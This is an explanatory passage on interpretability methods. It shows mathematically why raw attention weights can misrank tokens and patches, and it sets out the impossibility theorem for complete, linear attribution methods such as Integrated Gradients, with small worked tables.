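Lopardo, Precioso and Garreau (2024), in *Attention Meets Post-hoc Interpretability*, study a text classifier with a single attention layer followed by a linear classifier. It has no skip connections or MLPs. With one head, its output is

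f = Σₜ αₜ sₜ,

where αₜ is the class token's attention weight on token *t*, and sₜ is the dot product of that token's value vector with the classifier's weights. In other words, sₜ is what the output would be if the token received all the attention. The weights come from a softmax over the scores zₜ, each of which measures how well the class token's query matches a token's key.

An attention-based explanation of this model consists of the weights αₜ. A gradient-based one asks what happens when the token's vector eₜ changes. That affects the output in two ways, through sₜ and through zₜ:

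∂f/∂sₜ = αₜ,  ∂f/∂zₜ = αₜ (sₜ − f).

The second derivative follows from the softmax. If a token attracts more attention, the other tokens lose some, so the output rises only if this token's sₜ is above the current weighted average, which is f. Both sₜ and zₜ are linear functions of eₜ, so the chain rule gives

∂f/∂eₜ = αₜ · [a + (sₜ − f) · b],

where *a* is the direction in which a token's value score grows fastest and *b* the direction in which its attention score does. Attention appears in the gradient only as the factor in front. The weights alone leave out everything in the brackets, including whether the token raises or lowers the output.

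The same formula applies to patches. Suppose that the model scores "dog" for a picture with a dog, a cat and a wall:

| Patch | Attention weight α | Value score s | Contribution α · s | Effect of attracting more attention, α · (s − f) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dog | 0.4 | 3 | 1.2 | 0.92 |
| Cat | 0.5 | −1 | −0.5 | −0.85 |
| Wall | 0.1 | 0 | 0 | −0.07 |

The output is 1.2 − 0.5 = 0.7. Attention ranks the cat first, although the cat lowers the score for "dog". The wall contributes nothing, but more attention to it would slightly lower the output by taking attention from the other two.

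Lopardo and colleagues show a similar conflict between methods on a review that their model classified. Every method rated the word "questionable" as important, but only LIME and gradient times input marked it as negative. Attention gave its highest weight to "popular", which no other method ranked first.

They conclude that gradients and methods like LIME provide more useful information than attention weights do. The formula supports this conclusion for raw attention in this model. It is weaker evidence against methods like TransMM, which multiply attention by its gradient and so recover much of what the weights leave out. In a model with more layers, the tokens have already mixed before the last attention step, and no formula this short describes the result. The gradient also describes only small changes, so it can miss the effect of removing the whole dog.

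### Same score, opposite behavior

A better formula of the same type can't close the gap between small changes and whole contributions. In *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution* (2022), Bilodeau and colleagues proved this for methods that are both complete and linear. A method is complete if its scores add up to the difference between the output and a baseline output. It is linear if its explanation for the sum of two models is the sum of its explanations for each model. Integrated Gradients and Shapley values have both properties.

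According to the theorem, any score for a feature can be paired with any behavior of the model near the image as that feature varies. If the set of possible models is rich enough, it contains a model with exactly that behavior for which every complete and linear method gives the feature exactly that score.

An example with one input shows how this works. Take x = 2 with a baseline of 0, and compare three functions:

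| Function | Value at 0 | Value at 2 | Score of x | Effect of raising x slightly |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| max(0, x − 1) | 0 | 1 | 1 | Output rises |
| min(2x, 3 − x) | 0 | 1 | 1 | Output falls |
| x − 1 | −1 | 1 | 2 | Output rises |

The first two functions get the same score but change in opposite directions when x increases slightly. The first and third are identical for every x above 1 but get different scores. Across all possible models, someone who sees only the score can do no better than guess whether raising x would raise the output.

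The theorem doesn't cover methods that aren't complete, such as the plain gradient, raw attention, rollout, Grad-CAM and TransMM. The plain gradient gives the local slope by definition, but the other four may still be uninformative about local behavior.

The theorem also doesn't rule out other uses of the scores. In the table, the score is correct as a measure of how much the output would change if x went from 2 to the baseline, but it is a mistake to use it to predict the effect of a small change. The theorem shows only that misleading models exist, not how often training produces them, so in practice a score could still predict better than chance. One can measure the effect of a particular small change by making it and running the model again.

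The proof by Bilodeau and colleagues requires complicated models with many bends, but *Sum-of-Parts* (2023) proves that scores for single features fail even on very simple functions, as soon as one group of features interacts. It also proves that scores for whole groups can succeed in such cases, and presents a network that learns the groups and bases its predictions on them. Group scores would help when a model recognizes a dog only if an eye and an ear are both visible, since one score could cover both patches. They don't help with the functions in the table, which have only one input and so nothing to group.
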